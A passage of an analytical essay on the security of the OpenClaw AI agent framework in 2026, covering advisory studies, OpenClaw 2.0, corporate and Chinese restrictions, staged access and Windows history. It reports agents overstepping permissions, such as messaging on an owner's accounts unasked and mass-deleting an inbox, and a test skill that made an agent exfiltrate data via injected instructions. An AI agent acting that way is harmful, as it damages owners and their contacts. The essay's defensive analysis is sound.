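### A smaller core and more people

Moving features into plugins reduced the amount of outside code in a basic installation. OpenClaw (2026) counted 645 installed packages in a late-February version and 300 in version 2026.5.28. Other people maintain these packages and an attacker might tamper with them, so having fewer helps even owners who never change a setting. The download also shrank, from 43.3 megabytes at the end of March to 17.9.

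The move went badly at first. In an apology for its "rough week", OpenClaw (2026) admits that releases between 2026.4.24 and 2026.4.29 slowed gateways and left some installations stuck trying to repair their plugins. Some owners went back to older versions, and any who chose one from before 2026.4.22 also restored the four Claw Chain flaws, which the project had fixed only days earlier.

Steinberger acknowledged in the apology that too much of the release, review and support work still depended on him. He promised a long-term support version, which changes less often than the main one. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists such a version among the September fixes. According to OpenClaw, the foundation's first paid team had ten people, six of them engineers. The team works with volunteers, most of whom have day jobs, and uses a tool called ClawSweeper to sort incoming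 issues and code changes.

Several large companies contribute as well:

- NVIDIA gave engineering time and offers NemoClaw, a package that installs OpenClaw together with the OpenShell sandbox.
- Microsoft and GitHub helped through GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which teaches maintainers about security. Microsoft also contributes code, and its workplace agent Scout runs on OpenClaw's technology.
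- Tencent added full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, and its security team exchanges vulnerability information directly with the project.
- OpenAI supports the cost of running models and supplied Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws.

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has a team working on OpenClaw that includes a core maintainer. In September, Watt (2026) announced the company's sponsorship in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*.

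Help from companies is the strongest practical part of Steinberger's case. Open-source projects often have nobody with the time and money to repair them, whereas a company that builds a product on OpenClaw has a lasting reason to keep it secure. But companies mostly fix what they need, and Atlassian and others pushed for audit records and better separation between users, which matter much less to someone with one computer at home. OpenAI also employs Steinberger, so its help comes with some influence. The OpenClaw project describes this support but doesn't say how many fixes it produced.

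### Available code and reviewed code

The standard objection to Raymond is that hardly anyone may have read the code, even when everyone can. Fort wrote in February that millions of people were running OpenClaw and "very few have actually been auditing it". The automated system built by his company, AISLE, had found 15 of the 73 published flaws, and six sources shared 44 of the 75 credits. AISLE sells this kind of auditing, so it benefits from the complaint, but the credits support his claim. Reviewers did arrive, and the number of advisories had risen to 535 by the end of April, but many owners had given OpenClaw access to their accounts before then.

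Having more users does not solve this problem by itself. The users Raymond describes find bugs that get in their way, but a faulty permission check may not inconvenience anyone until somebody tries to abuse it. Popularity helps security only if it attracts people who deliberately attack the program and look at its neglected parts. FFmpeg, an open-source video program, is widely used, yet AISLE reported in August that one of its flaws had survived for 19 years.

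Many reviews don't guarantee good coverage either. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer whose project had been through a security audit and countless AI scans, and Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. ClawBeat reports that the same programme had confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw by September, none of them critical.

OpenClaw's code also changes too fast for a review to stay current. The project had more than 80,000 commits on GitHub by 26 August, up from 10,000 in February, an average of over 350 a day. Some of those commits were security fixes, but any commit could also introduce a new flaw.

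It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from openness and how much from fame. A closed program with as many users would also have attracted researchers, and its owner could have paid them. But open code let outsiders such as O'Reilly and AISLE send fixes along with their findings, which is especially useful to an overloaded team.

Attackers can read the code too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to patch.

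## The view that the design must change, not only the bugs

Advocates of redesign accept that OpenClaw's maintainers fix flaws quickly and that outsiders find many of them. But they argue that a quick fix can leave the cause in place, as happened with the gateway, where researchers kept finding new paths that relied on the same mistaken assumption. The best evidence that the problem extends beyond the gateway comes from two 2026 university studies, one based on the project's security advisories and the other on public reports by users and developers.

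### The same decision in many places

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified 470 OpenClaw advisories dated between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They assigned each advisory to one of ten parts of the system and worked out at which of six stages of an attack each part is exposed. The stages range from getting hostile text into the system to doing damage. They also compared the code before and after selected repairs, mostly from the 190 advisories they had by the end of February.

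| Part of the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Checks on shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handing tool calls to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model receives | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

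The low figure for text the model receives says little about the danger, because OpenClaw closes most reports that involve only prompt injection.

The study's central finding is that each part of OpenClaw has its own rules for what to trust, often with separate checks for each call from one part of the code to another. This is clearest in the chat channels, where OpenClaw had adapters for fifteen messaging platforms and each developer had written the sender check independently. Thirteen advisories describe the same mistake, in which an adapter identified permitted people by a name that users can change instead of the permanent identifier that the platform assigns. A stranger could therefore pass as someone on the owner's list.

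The repairs were simple. Developers mostly deleted the comparison by name. For Telegram, they also reversed a test that had treated accepting a username as correct, and wrote a tool to convert the usernames in owners' existing lists to permanent numbers. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all thirteen flaws. This is the most convincing part of their case, because each platform's documentation already described the correct method.

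Separate checks cause a second problem when flaws combine. Each part relies on an assumption about the requests it receives from other parts, which may be reasonable as long as those parts work correctly. The researchers describe three flaws, none rated critical, that together would have let an attacker run commands on the owner's machine without logging in. Developers have fixed all three, but each severity score covered only one flaw, so maintainers could not see the combined danger from the scores. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Most of those combinations are probably harmless, but a developer who repairs one part has no particular reason to examine them.

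Suwansathit and colleagues go too far when they call such attacks "systematically resistant" to local repairs. An attack that needs three flaws fails once developers fix any one of them, so ordinary patching stops every reported combination. It does much less to prevent combinations that nobody has put together yet, and any new flaw may complete one.

The proposed remedy is a single policy check between the framework's parts. Every request would carry a record of its origin, such as the owner, another agent or a web page, and the check would decide whether to allow that action, with those parameters, from that origin. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then tries to email a tax return to an unfamiliar address. The email tool receives only a properly formed request from the agent, but a check with a record of the web page could refuse the request or ask the owner.

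A language model mixes everything it reads, so the runtime can record that a web page was in the model's input but cannot tell whether the page or the owner's request led to a particular tool call. A strict rule would therefore restrict the agent after almost any web search, and a loose one would let it send out the tax return. Suwansathit and colleagues propose the policy check without building it, so their paper doesn't show how often it would interfere with the owner's requests.

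OpenClaw already had a small version of the idea. In one early flaw, a message from one agent session to another appeared to the receiving model as user input. Developers fixed this by labelling such messages by origin, with separate values for outside users, other sessions and the system itself. A single advisory can therefore lead to a design change, which counts in favour of the public-hardening view.

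### Why reading a command does not reveal what it will do

The 77 advisories about command checks have a different cause. OpenClaw's command allowlist compares the text of a command with what the owner has permitted. The text then goes to a shell, a program that interprets commands and may expand or rearrange them before running them. The program that the shell starts can read settings, load more code or start other programs. The same text can therefore do different things on two machines, and a command can be rewritten without changing what it does. For example, an owner who approves a script by name approves whatever the file contains when it runs.

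No amount of care removes this problem entirely. Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in the theory of computation, implies that no method can determine for every program whether it will do a particular thing, such as delete a file. A checker can still be safe if it refuses everything it can't analyse, but it will then refuse many harmless commands. OpenClaw's checker had sometimes let through commands it did not recognise.

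Developers fixed three of these flaws as separate bugs between 22 and 24 February, although all three came from the assumption that the text identifies the command. One repair needed a new component because the existing code could not represent the case. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend interpreting commands as the shell would and refusing unclear ones. Alternatively, OpenClaw could start a permitted program directly, without a shell. That would remove one layer of interpretation, but the program could still do something the owner did not expect.

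OpenClaw's developers largely agree about the limit. The project's trust model describes command approvals as guardrails that do not account for everything an interpreter might load, and it recommends sandboxing and a separate machine when an owner needs a strong boundary. The remaining disagreement is about which protections should be on by default.

### What users and developers reported

Akhond and colleagues at York University in Toronto studied what goes wrong outside the laboratory. They collected more than 25,000 posts, dated January to July 2026, from thirteen OpenClaw-related Reddit forums and used two language models to find those that might concern security. Both models selected 1,218 posts, and human reviewers kept 162 of them. The researchers added the 180 issues from OpenClaw's public tracker that described a concrete concern.

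They then labelled each report using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software mistakes. Two people judged each report, and a third settled disagreements. A report could receive several labels, and there were 521 in total, of 59 kinds. Access problems made up 184 of them, or 35.3 percent. These included exposed gateways, weak logins and agents that exceeded their permissions, such as one that began sending messages on its owner's Discord and Instagram accounts without being told to. Exposure of sensitive information made up 18.4 percent, injection 16.7 percent and unsafe execution 11.7 percent.

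Most of these weaknesses also occur in ordinary software. Akhond and colleagues identify six mechanisms that make them worse in an agent:

- The model is open to prompt injection from emails and web pages.
- The model uses a tool with more power than the task requires, so a request to read one file may run with access to all of them.
- The agent keeps private material in its memory and working text, from which it can reappear in replies, logs or dashboards.
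- A skill or plugin from a stranger gains the trust and access that the owner gave to the agent.
- An agent that runs unattended can repeat a mistake for hours. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text for which model companies charge.
- Missing logs and approval steps leave the owner unable to find out what the agent did or why.

A patch can fix a single case of any of these problems, but the mechanisms behind them come from how an agent connects a model to tools, memory and accounts. Akhond and colleagues conclude that developers should grant permissions for each task and action instead of giving the agent broad access at the start.

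Reddit users had independently reached similar conclusions. The researchers extracted 543 pieces of practical advice from 315 comments. The most common advice, at 27 percent, was to limit the agent's access, and one commenter suggested giving it a GitHub token that could only propose code changes. Isolating the agent in a container or virtual machine made up 17 percent, monitoring 14 percent, and caution about skills and plugins 12 percent. Protecting credentials, requiring human approval and closing off the network each made up 10 percent. The researchers infer that users are compensating for the lack of safeguards the program should have built in. They may be right, although people on a technical forum would give much of the same advice about any program that runs on a server.

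The 35.3 percent figure is a share of labels, not of reports, owners or losses. Reddit posts received about two labels each and GitHub issues about one, so Reddit supplied 63 percent of the labels from 47 percent of the reports. A long, worried post therefore counts for more than a precise bug report. Some posts also pass on news or describe what might happen. In the post that gave the study its title, the writer warns that a malicious email could make an agent leak data. The researchers did not test whether any of the reported weaknesses was exploitable.

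The search may also have missed many reports. The researchers checked 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found nothing relevant. That is reassuring, but still compatible with about 1.5 percent of the rejected posts being relevant. At that rate, the roughly 24,000 discarded posts could include as many as 350 missed reports, over twice the number they kept. Akhond and colleagues treat their counts as minimums. Owners who lost data without noticing would not have posted at all.

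Still, the two studies used different evidence and found problems in much the same place. In the Texas data, 51 percent of the advisories concern the gateway or the chat channels, whose main security task is to control access. Access problems are also common in ordinary web software, so this agreement alone doesn't establish that OpenClaw's architecture caused them. The thirteen advisories about sender names are better evidence of that, because the researchers traced the same error to the lack of a shared component.

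### OpenClaw 2.0 as a test

OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026 as version 2026.8.1, gave the project a rare chance to change the design. The project counted 933 contributors to the release and more than 16,000 sets of code changes, about half of all those it had ever accepted. The developers had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, but the work spread to every part of the program. They had averaged a release about every two days, then released nothing for nearly seven weeks. Rebuilding also creates a security risk, because repairs held for a large release don't protect users until it comes out.

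Several changes go beyond fixing single bugs. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, an approval now applies only to the exact request, command, session and person it was given for. If the owner approves a script, the software checks that it hasn't changed before running it, and may ask again when a command could launch something else. Each session can have read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, and only administrators can choose full access. When an owner removes a paired device, the device loses its access.

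The release also includes a shared component that grades how reliably a chat platform identifies a sender, and a warning about allowlist entries based on changeable names. This is close to what the Texas team had recommended in April. The developers may not have read the paper, but they replaced some scattered decisions with shared ones, as advocates of redesign recommend.

Sessions that began before the upgrade and had no mode keep their old settings, so the new session modes reach fewer people than they could. File protection is also incomplete, because the software still checks a file's location in a separate step before the file operation. The same kind of gap between check and operation caused two of the Claw Chain flaws in April.

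Critics raised three further points about 2.0, and the project's documentation confirms all of them. First, the sandbox is still off by default. OpenClaw writes in the release notes that "direct execution remains the default". Administrators can require a sandbox for guests and certain other users, but this doesn't protect someone who installs the program on their own and accepts the defaults.

Second, OpenClaw does not encrypt the secrets it stores. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, criticised earlier versions for keeping tokens and API keys in unencrypted files and recommended using the operating system's protected storage. Version 2.0 introduced a Secret Store, but its contents are "not encrypted at rest" and rely on folder permissions for protection. Owners can instead keep secrets in the password manager 1Password or in HashiCorp's Vault.

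Encryption would help against a stolen disk or a copied backup. It would do less against a program running under the owner's account, because a gateway that works unattended must unlock the secrets without anybody typing a password. OpenClaw 2.0 can insert a protected credential into an approved web request without showing it to the model, which may be the more important improvement. This works only for certain commands that run on the gateway's own machine, not in containers, so an owner who turns on the sandbox can't use this protection inside it. The Texas study describes this sort of gap between layers.

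Third, shared sessions are not a security boundary. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reported that owners can decide whether a colleague may read, suggest changes or take part, but that these controls do not isolate users from one another. OpenClaw openly states this limit and tells people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways. Pogorelec also found that the browser keeps an unencrypted copy of part of the transcript to start faster.

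According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, the next month's release gave agents on a shared gateway default access to other users' transcripts, so owners must now restrict that access themselves. This loosened the default only weeks after 2.0 had added controls for working together, and owners who skip the upgrade note may not know about the change.

By late November the project had also announced OpenClaw Enterprise, which it describes as a platform for managing persistent agents in sensitive environments. Organisations may get stronger separation from it, while the ordinary installation keeps its permissive settings.

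### The cost of strict defaults, and NanoClaw's alternative

OpenClaw replies that most people install it for their own use, and that strict defaults would take away what they installed it for. The United Nations University partly supports this. It considers the single-user design correct for an assistant on a person's own machine, but a security failure once an organisation shares the assistant.

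These restrictions make an agent less useful and harder to run. An agent that must ask before each command cannot restart a failed website while its owner is asleep, and an owner who gets thirty requests a day will soon approve them without reading. A sandboxed agent can't tidy the downloads folder until the owner gives it access. digitalknk's *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, a user-written guide, tells owners to make a backup before tightening settings, because the changes can break chat connections or lock out a forgotten device.

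This reply is much stronger against constant approval requests than against a sandbox. Approvals take up the owner's attention every day, whereas a sandbox mostly requires the owner to decide at the start which folders and services the agent needs. Approvals also don't have to cover every command. OpenClaw has an optional auto mode in which fixed rules run first, an automatic review checks low-risk commands that the rules don't cover, and a person can still decide. The project could make that mode the default and let experienced owners turn it off. It made a stricter change of the same kind in January, when it banned gateways without authentication.

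OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off until the owner finds it and turns it on. NanoClaw, a much smaller open-source agent framework, runs agents in containers by default, so an agent can reach only the folders that the owner has made available. Giving it access to more of the machine takes some effort. If the model misunderstands a request and deletes everything it can find, the owner loses only the contents of those folders. NanoClaw also depends less on predicting what a command will do, because the container limits the damage from a wrong prediction.

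A container with the wrong settings, however, may not isolate an agent. Until a fix in February, OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the container software, without checking whether they would undo the isolation. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests there had been little checking before. NanoClaw's owners can make a similar mistake by giving an agent access to their whole home folder when a task needs only one file.

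A container also does not protect the accounts an agent is supposed to use. If the owner gives the agent a token that can send and delete mail, the token works just as well inside the container. NanoClaw's design therefore addresses only the part of the redesign view that concerns the owner's computer. Protecting the mailbox would also require a token with fewer permissions, or a check on each message before it goes out.

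## The view that access should be restricted first

Supporters of restriction first point to email, which neither a better sandbox nor a faster patch fully protects. People usually reset their other passwords through their main email account, so one failure can expose accounts they never connected to the agent. A later patch also cannot recover private messages that have already left the machine.

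The argument is mostly about who gets harmed while developers learn. Public failure is a reasonable way to find bugs in a photo editor, because an early user loses an afternoon's work at worst. An early user of an agent may lose money or a job. A stolen transcript also harms friends whose messages are in it, and they never agreed to try anything. Supporters of restriction conclude that developers should find the flaws with test accounts before giving agents access to real ones.

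Many owners accept the risk without knowing what they are accepting. Fortune (2026) reports that wrong permission settings can give OpenClaw more authority than its owner realises. The agent also chooses when to use its skills and how to combine them, so a small mistake can grow.

*Running OpenClaw safely*, published by Microsoft's Defender security team on 19 February 2026, makes the most detailed technical case for restricting access first. It describes OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials", because the program reads strangers' text and runs strangers' skills while holding its owner's logins. The paper says OpenClaw is unsuitable for an ordinary work or personal computer and suggests that most organisations should perhaps not deploy it at all. The objection is to what the program is for, so hundreds of patches do not address it. The same objection applies to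 almost any agent with the same access, including those sold by large companies.

### Who restricted OpenClaw

Some of the earliest bans came from South Korea. Financial News (2026) reported in February that the internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had restricted OpenClaw at work. Kakao said it was restricting the tool on its internal network and work devices to protect its information assets. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that banned it, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it is weaker evidence than Kakao's own statement.

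Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco, which sells security software, called OpenClaw "groundbreaking" as a product and "an absolute nightmare" for security. Their main complaint was that security was optional rather than built in. They tried one malicious skill, which made the agent send data to an outside server without telling the owner, and concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively". One skill is a small sample, and their post also announced Cisco's tool for scanning skills. But their point about optional security still held in August, when OpenClaw 2.0 came out with the sandbox off.

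Shadow, one of OpenClaw's own maintainers, warned on Discord in January that the project was "far too dangerous" for people who didn't know how to use a command line. The advice is honest, but command-line skill is a poor filter. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* identifies the woman whose agent began mass-deleting her email as an alignment director at Meta, who presumably has that skill. People without it can also pay someone to install the program. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* reports that engineers in China charged 500 yuan, about $72, to come and do so. The developers of OpenClaw 2.0 then set out to make installation easier for everybody, which removed much of the remaining barrier.

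### China's limits and China's subsidies

The Chinese government went furthest. On 10 March, its computer emergency response team warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). A day later, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices (*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, carried in The Star, 2026).

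Some notices banned certain employees from installing it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required prior approval. Several told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026).

The texts that the authorities did publish are milder. The industry ministry's vulnerability platform issued six things to do and six to avoid when using the "lobster", as Chinese users call OpenClaw. Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) reproduces them. The platform advised companies to keep the agent away from production systems and allow no unapproved installation on an internal network. It also said a person should confirm important actions such as deleting files or sending data. It told individuals to encrypt their stored keys,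 but OpenClaw's Secret Store still did not encrypt them more than five months later. A separate warning to industrial companies, also on Huanqiu, advised against giving OpenClaw system-level permissions in principle.

These texts set conditions for use, so the evidence for outright bans comes from press reports. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*, which covers events into May, also describes bans at state-owned enterprises and several schools. The restrictions are probably still in force, since no Chinese authority appears to have announced their end. The direction of policy is less clear, because on 8 May three central bodies issued guidelines that, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), are meant to promote agents as well as regulate them. University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见*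 (2026) counts 19 priority fields, including e-government and banking. An agency could follow both the restrictions and the guidelines by using an agent other than the restricted one.

Meanwhile, the local governments of Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei offered subsidies of up to 5 million yuan to businesses that built on OpenClaw, according to Adversa AI. *China Orders State Firms to Rip Out OpenClaw AI Over Security Fears* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Shenzhen's Futian district used it for civil-service work.

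The two policies can be reconciled, because a government can keep a program off its own computers and still want an industry around it. But the result is close to what supporters of restriction object to, since the state protected its own data while private users, some attracted by subsidised products, went on finding the flaws. The Korean bans have the same limitation. Kakao's notice protects the company but not an employee who connects an agent to a personal mailbox at home.

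### What each kind of restriction would have prevented

A ban would have prevented every known incident for the people who obeyed it, but they would also have lost everything useful that the agent did for them. Two other approaches allow some use. Separation means running the agent on its own machine with its own accounts. Staged access means giving the agent few permissions at first and adding more as evidence of safe behaviour accumulates. Nobody has tested either approach against the incidents of 2026, so the table gives a judgement based on how each failure worked.

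| Failure | Separate machine and accounts | Access in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gateways open to the internet | Strangers still get in, but find only the agent's own accounts | Strangers still get in, but a new agent holds few credentials |
| Link that gave away the access token | Attacker controls a spare machine | Attacker reaches fewer accounts |
| Moltbook's open database | Agent's Moltbook account still lost, but the owner's main email address can stay out of it | Prevented if outside services come late |
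| Claw Chain | Damage mostly stays on the spare machine | Little effect on the flaws themselves |
| Malicious skills | They steal only what the agent has | Prevented while strangers' skills are off limits |
| Agent deleting its owner's inbox | Prevented, because the agent has no access to that inbox | Prevented while the software blocks deletion without approval |

Running an agent on a separate machine works well only if its accounts are separate too. Many of the gateways exposed in January ran on rented servers, which are already separate machines, but still held credentials for their owners' real applications. Microsoft's Defender team therefore asked for a separate machine and separate accounts, along with non-sensitive data and a plan for rebuilding the machine. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* similarly treats OpenClaw as a research project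 for a disposable sandbox.

A fully separated agent has no access to its owner's mailbox, so it cannot find last month's electricity bill there. A partial solution is to give the agent its own address and forward it the messages it needs. Omar Shahine, a Microsoft vice president, set up his home agent with its own Apple ID and email address, according to Microsoft. An attacker who took over an agent restricted to forwarded mail would get only those messages, not twenty years of correspondence. But the agent will miss anything the owner doesn't forward.

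Staged access is meant to keep more of the benefit. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a version called graduated autonomy in its *Case Study* (2026). An agent may handle low-risk work alone but needs approval for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. China's May guidelines similarly distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those the agent makes with the user's authorisation, and those it makes alone, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026).

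Both schemes sort decisions by how much authority the agent should have. The restriction view also needs a rule for when to give an agent its next permission, and that rule is hard to set. Suppose an owner wants 95 percent confidence that the agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one task in a thousand. If the tasks are similar and independent, the agent must complete about 3,000 of them without a serious mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At twenty tasks a day, that takes five months. OpenClaw would have changed many times by then, so the record would mostly describe a program the owner no longer runs. The owner would also learn little from the record about attackers, who choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

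Testing the limits takes much less time than testing the agent's judgement. IMDA advises organisations to set pass and fail criteria before deployment and then ask the agent for things it should not be able to do, such as opening a forbidden file. They should also ask it to "clean up the folder" and check that it stops for approval before deleting anything. The system itself should enforce the approval step, because the model may lose track of an instruction to ask, and the agent should not be able to switch off its own logs or emergency stop. An owner can repeat these tests after each update. Staged access is therefore more convincing when each step adds a permission whose limits someone has tested than when it relies on a few weeks without incident.

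### Hidden use, missing reports and lost benefits

Critics of bans reply that people will use the program anyway. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* says employees will inevitably try such tools at work. Chang and colleagues worry about "shadow AI", meaning risky tools that staff bring in without telling anyone. A hidden agent is worse than a permitted one because the security team can't update it or cancel its credentials.

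This is plausible, though neither source measures how often it happens. It is also a stronger argument against vague or punitive bans than against restriction in general. Forrester recommends publishing a clear position on whether staff may run personal agents with work identities, and that position can be that they may not. The Chinese notices telling staff to report existing installations were at least an attempt to reveal hidden use. Permitting agents doesn't guarantee visibility either. A specialist told VentureBeat that companies try out agents, lose interest and leave them running with their credentials intact.

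A second reply is that restriction would deprive the project's developers of the reports they learn from. This is mostly wrong for security flaws, because the researchers at Cyera and AISLE needed only the code and a test installation, and could have done the same work without any public users. Accidents, however, may appear only in real use. The Star mentions an agent that sent hundreds of unwanted messages after its owner gave it access to iMessage, and a test account with three invented contacts might never show that behaviour. Wide use also brought in engineers from companies such as Tencent, which had products of their own to protect. A general ban would have harmed the project more by keeping those engineers away than by reducing the number of bug reports.

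People who use agents find them useful. In Cisco's announcement of DefenseClaw, a set of free controls for OpenClaw, an executive describes how his family uses an agent for the children's schedules, the school lunch menu and tennis draws. He also writes that he is "terrified" by how exposed it could be, but he proposes scanning skills and blocking dangerous ones rather than giving up the agent. Within about two months, Cisco had gone from calling OpenClaw a nightmare to helping people run it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) also acknowledges "real productivity benefits" alongside serious risks. None of these accounts quantifies the benefits, so they are hard to weigh against harms such as a stolen mailbox.

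### Microsoft's change of stance

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an investor conference in early March that he could not launch OpenClaw because people would consider it "Microsoft launching a virus". He called it "a fantastic innovation" in the same answer, quoted in Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026). About a week earlier, Shahine had shown colleagues his own OpenClaw agent, and by the end of March his job was to bring such agents to Microsoft's office software. According to GeekWire, more than 3,000 employees a day were using the internal version, ClawPilot, by 1 May, up from 100 the week before. Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* (2026) reported that in June the company announced Scout, an always-on agent that runs on OpenClaw, at a conference where Nadella also brought Steinberger on stage.

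Barry (2026), in *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.'*, quotes Zbyněk Sopuch of the data-security company Safetica, who concludes that competitive pressure "will almost always win in the end". Competitive pressure is part of the explanation, but Microsoft's Scout was more restricted than what Nadella had refused to release. Each Scout agent has its own identity in the company's login system, in line with the Defender team's February advice, and credentials limited to the task. Scout was also still in private preview, open only to selected customers whose administrators had set up the required controls.

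The Defender team advised giving OpenClaw access only to non-sensitive information. Scout departs from that advice by working across Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint, where a company keeps most of its sensitive data.

The rollout also resembled staged access, growing from a hundred users to thousands and then to a preview for customers, but a thirtyfold increase in a week left little time to learn from the first hundred. Internal planning documents that 404 Media obtained labelled the first phase "Make people addicted". In them, Shahine noted "high retention and intensity of usage" in early pilots, which measure how much people liked the agent. Barry's account of the documents mentions no safety result that Microsoft required before expanding access.

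## What made browsers and operating systems safer

Around 2001, Windows had the sort of reputation for insecurity that OpenClaw acquired in 2026. People on all sides of the argument about agents now cite how Windows, and later web browsers, became safer. Supporters of public hardening can say that both had serious flaws and improved while millions of people were using them. Supporters of a redesign can answer that both improved only after their makers rebuilt large parts of them. Supporters of restriction can point out that Microsoft stopped work on new versions of Windows for weeks to look for flaws. All of this is true, so the important question is how much of the improvement came from patches and how much from the larger changes that public failures provoked.

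### Windows after the worms

In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next), spread through Microsoft's web server software. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Code Red used a flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. In January 2003 the Slammer worm used one patched six months earlier, and that August the Blaster worm used one patched less than four weeks earlier. Each time, many owners had not installed the patch.

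Microsoft changed its priorities between the two waves. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, then its chief software architect, wrote to all employees that security now came before new features. He wanted computing to become as dependable as "electricity, water service and telephony" (quoted in Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*). Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* links his memo to Code Red, Nimda and the earlier email worm "I Love You". Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top.

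The Register, which reprinted the memo, scornfully complained that Microsoft had needed years of "grinding public humiliation" before it stopped Outlook, its email program, from launching malicious attachments automatically. The complaint also shows that public humiliation eventually led Microsoft to change a default.

Worms were one of several causes of Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Microsoft security engineer Michael Howard recalls that he spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates in December 2001 and gave him his book on secure programming, which Gates read within days. In *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, Thurrott (2002) traces the initiative to the reaction of another executive, Jim Allchin, to an embarrassing flaw in the newly released Windows XP.

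Microsoft then halted much of its Windows development, though accounts differ about how long. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide that cites the New York Times, describes a plan for 7,000 programmers to stop work for February 2002 and take security training. Swoyer (2003), in *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*, also describes a month-long course. Thurrott reports a stop of 10 to 12 weeks while developers searched the source code for flaws. The training probably took about a month and the search took the rest. If all 7,000 people stopped for ten weeks, the effort took more than 1,300 person-years, whereas OpenClaw's first paid team had ten people.

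Flaws kept appearing at first. Microsoft issued 60 security bulletins in 2001 and 48 more in 2002 by mid-September. Windows Server 2003, the first new version of Windows after the halt, went on sale in April 2003. MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) noted that Microsoft published two new critical bulletins the night before the launch and admitted a fault in another critical patch the day after. The magazine expected that it would take several years for redesigned servers to make up even half of those in use.

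The new server did better than the old one, though. Microsoft counted nine security bulletins rated critical or important in the new server's first 320 days on the market, against 40 for Windows 2000 Server over the same period. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives later totals of 24 and 62. These are Microsoft's own counts, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. The new server also inherited code that outsiders had been searching for three years, so earlier patches account for some of the improvement. But researchers were probably looking harder in 2003 than in 2000, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

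Microsoft made the emergency measures permanent as the Security Development Lifecycle. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* describes the steps. Developers write a threat model while they design a product, run tools that scan the code for errors while they write it, and then review and attack the code in a concentrated "security push". A team independent of the developers does a final review before release. Developers must also give software only the privileges it needs and switch off features that most people don't need.

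Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* says company leaders approved the lifecycle about two years after the first training. Howard told eWeek that the lifecycle was "absolutely mandatory" and that the order came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer. Microsoft's programmers had to follow it, but a volunteer who dislikes OpenClaw's procedures can stop contributing.

The change that reached most home users was Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004. It turned on XP's built-in firewall, which had been off by default since XP's release in 2001. The firewall blocked unsolicited incoming connections, which Blaster had used to reach a flawed service on ordinary PCs. With the firewall on, a worm of that type could not reach the flawed service, even on an unpatched PC.

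The firewall's effect is hard to isolate, because Service Pack 2 also pressed owners to turn on automatic updates and many homes were getting routers that blocked the same connections. Still, for almost three years, through both Slammer and Blaster, XP included a suitable firewall that was off by default, so most owners got no benefit from it. OpenClaw 2.0's sandbox is also off by default.

### Whether patches use up the flaws

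A patch closes a reported flaw. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, each patch also leaves fewer for attackers to find. This second benefit is much less certain than it sounds, as the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005).

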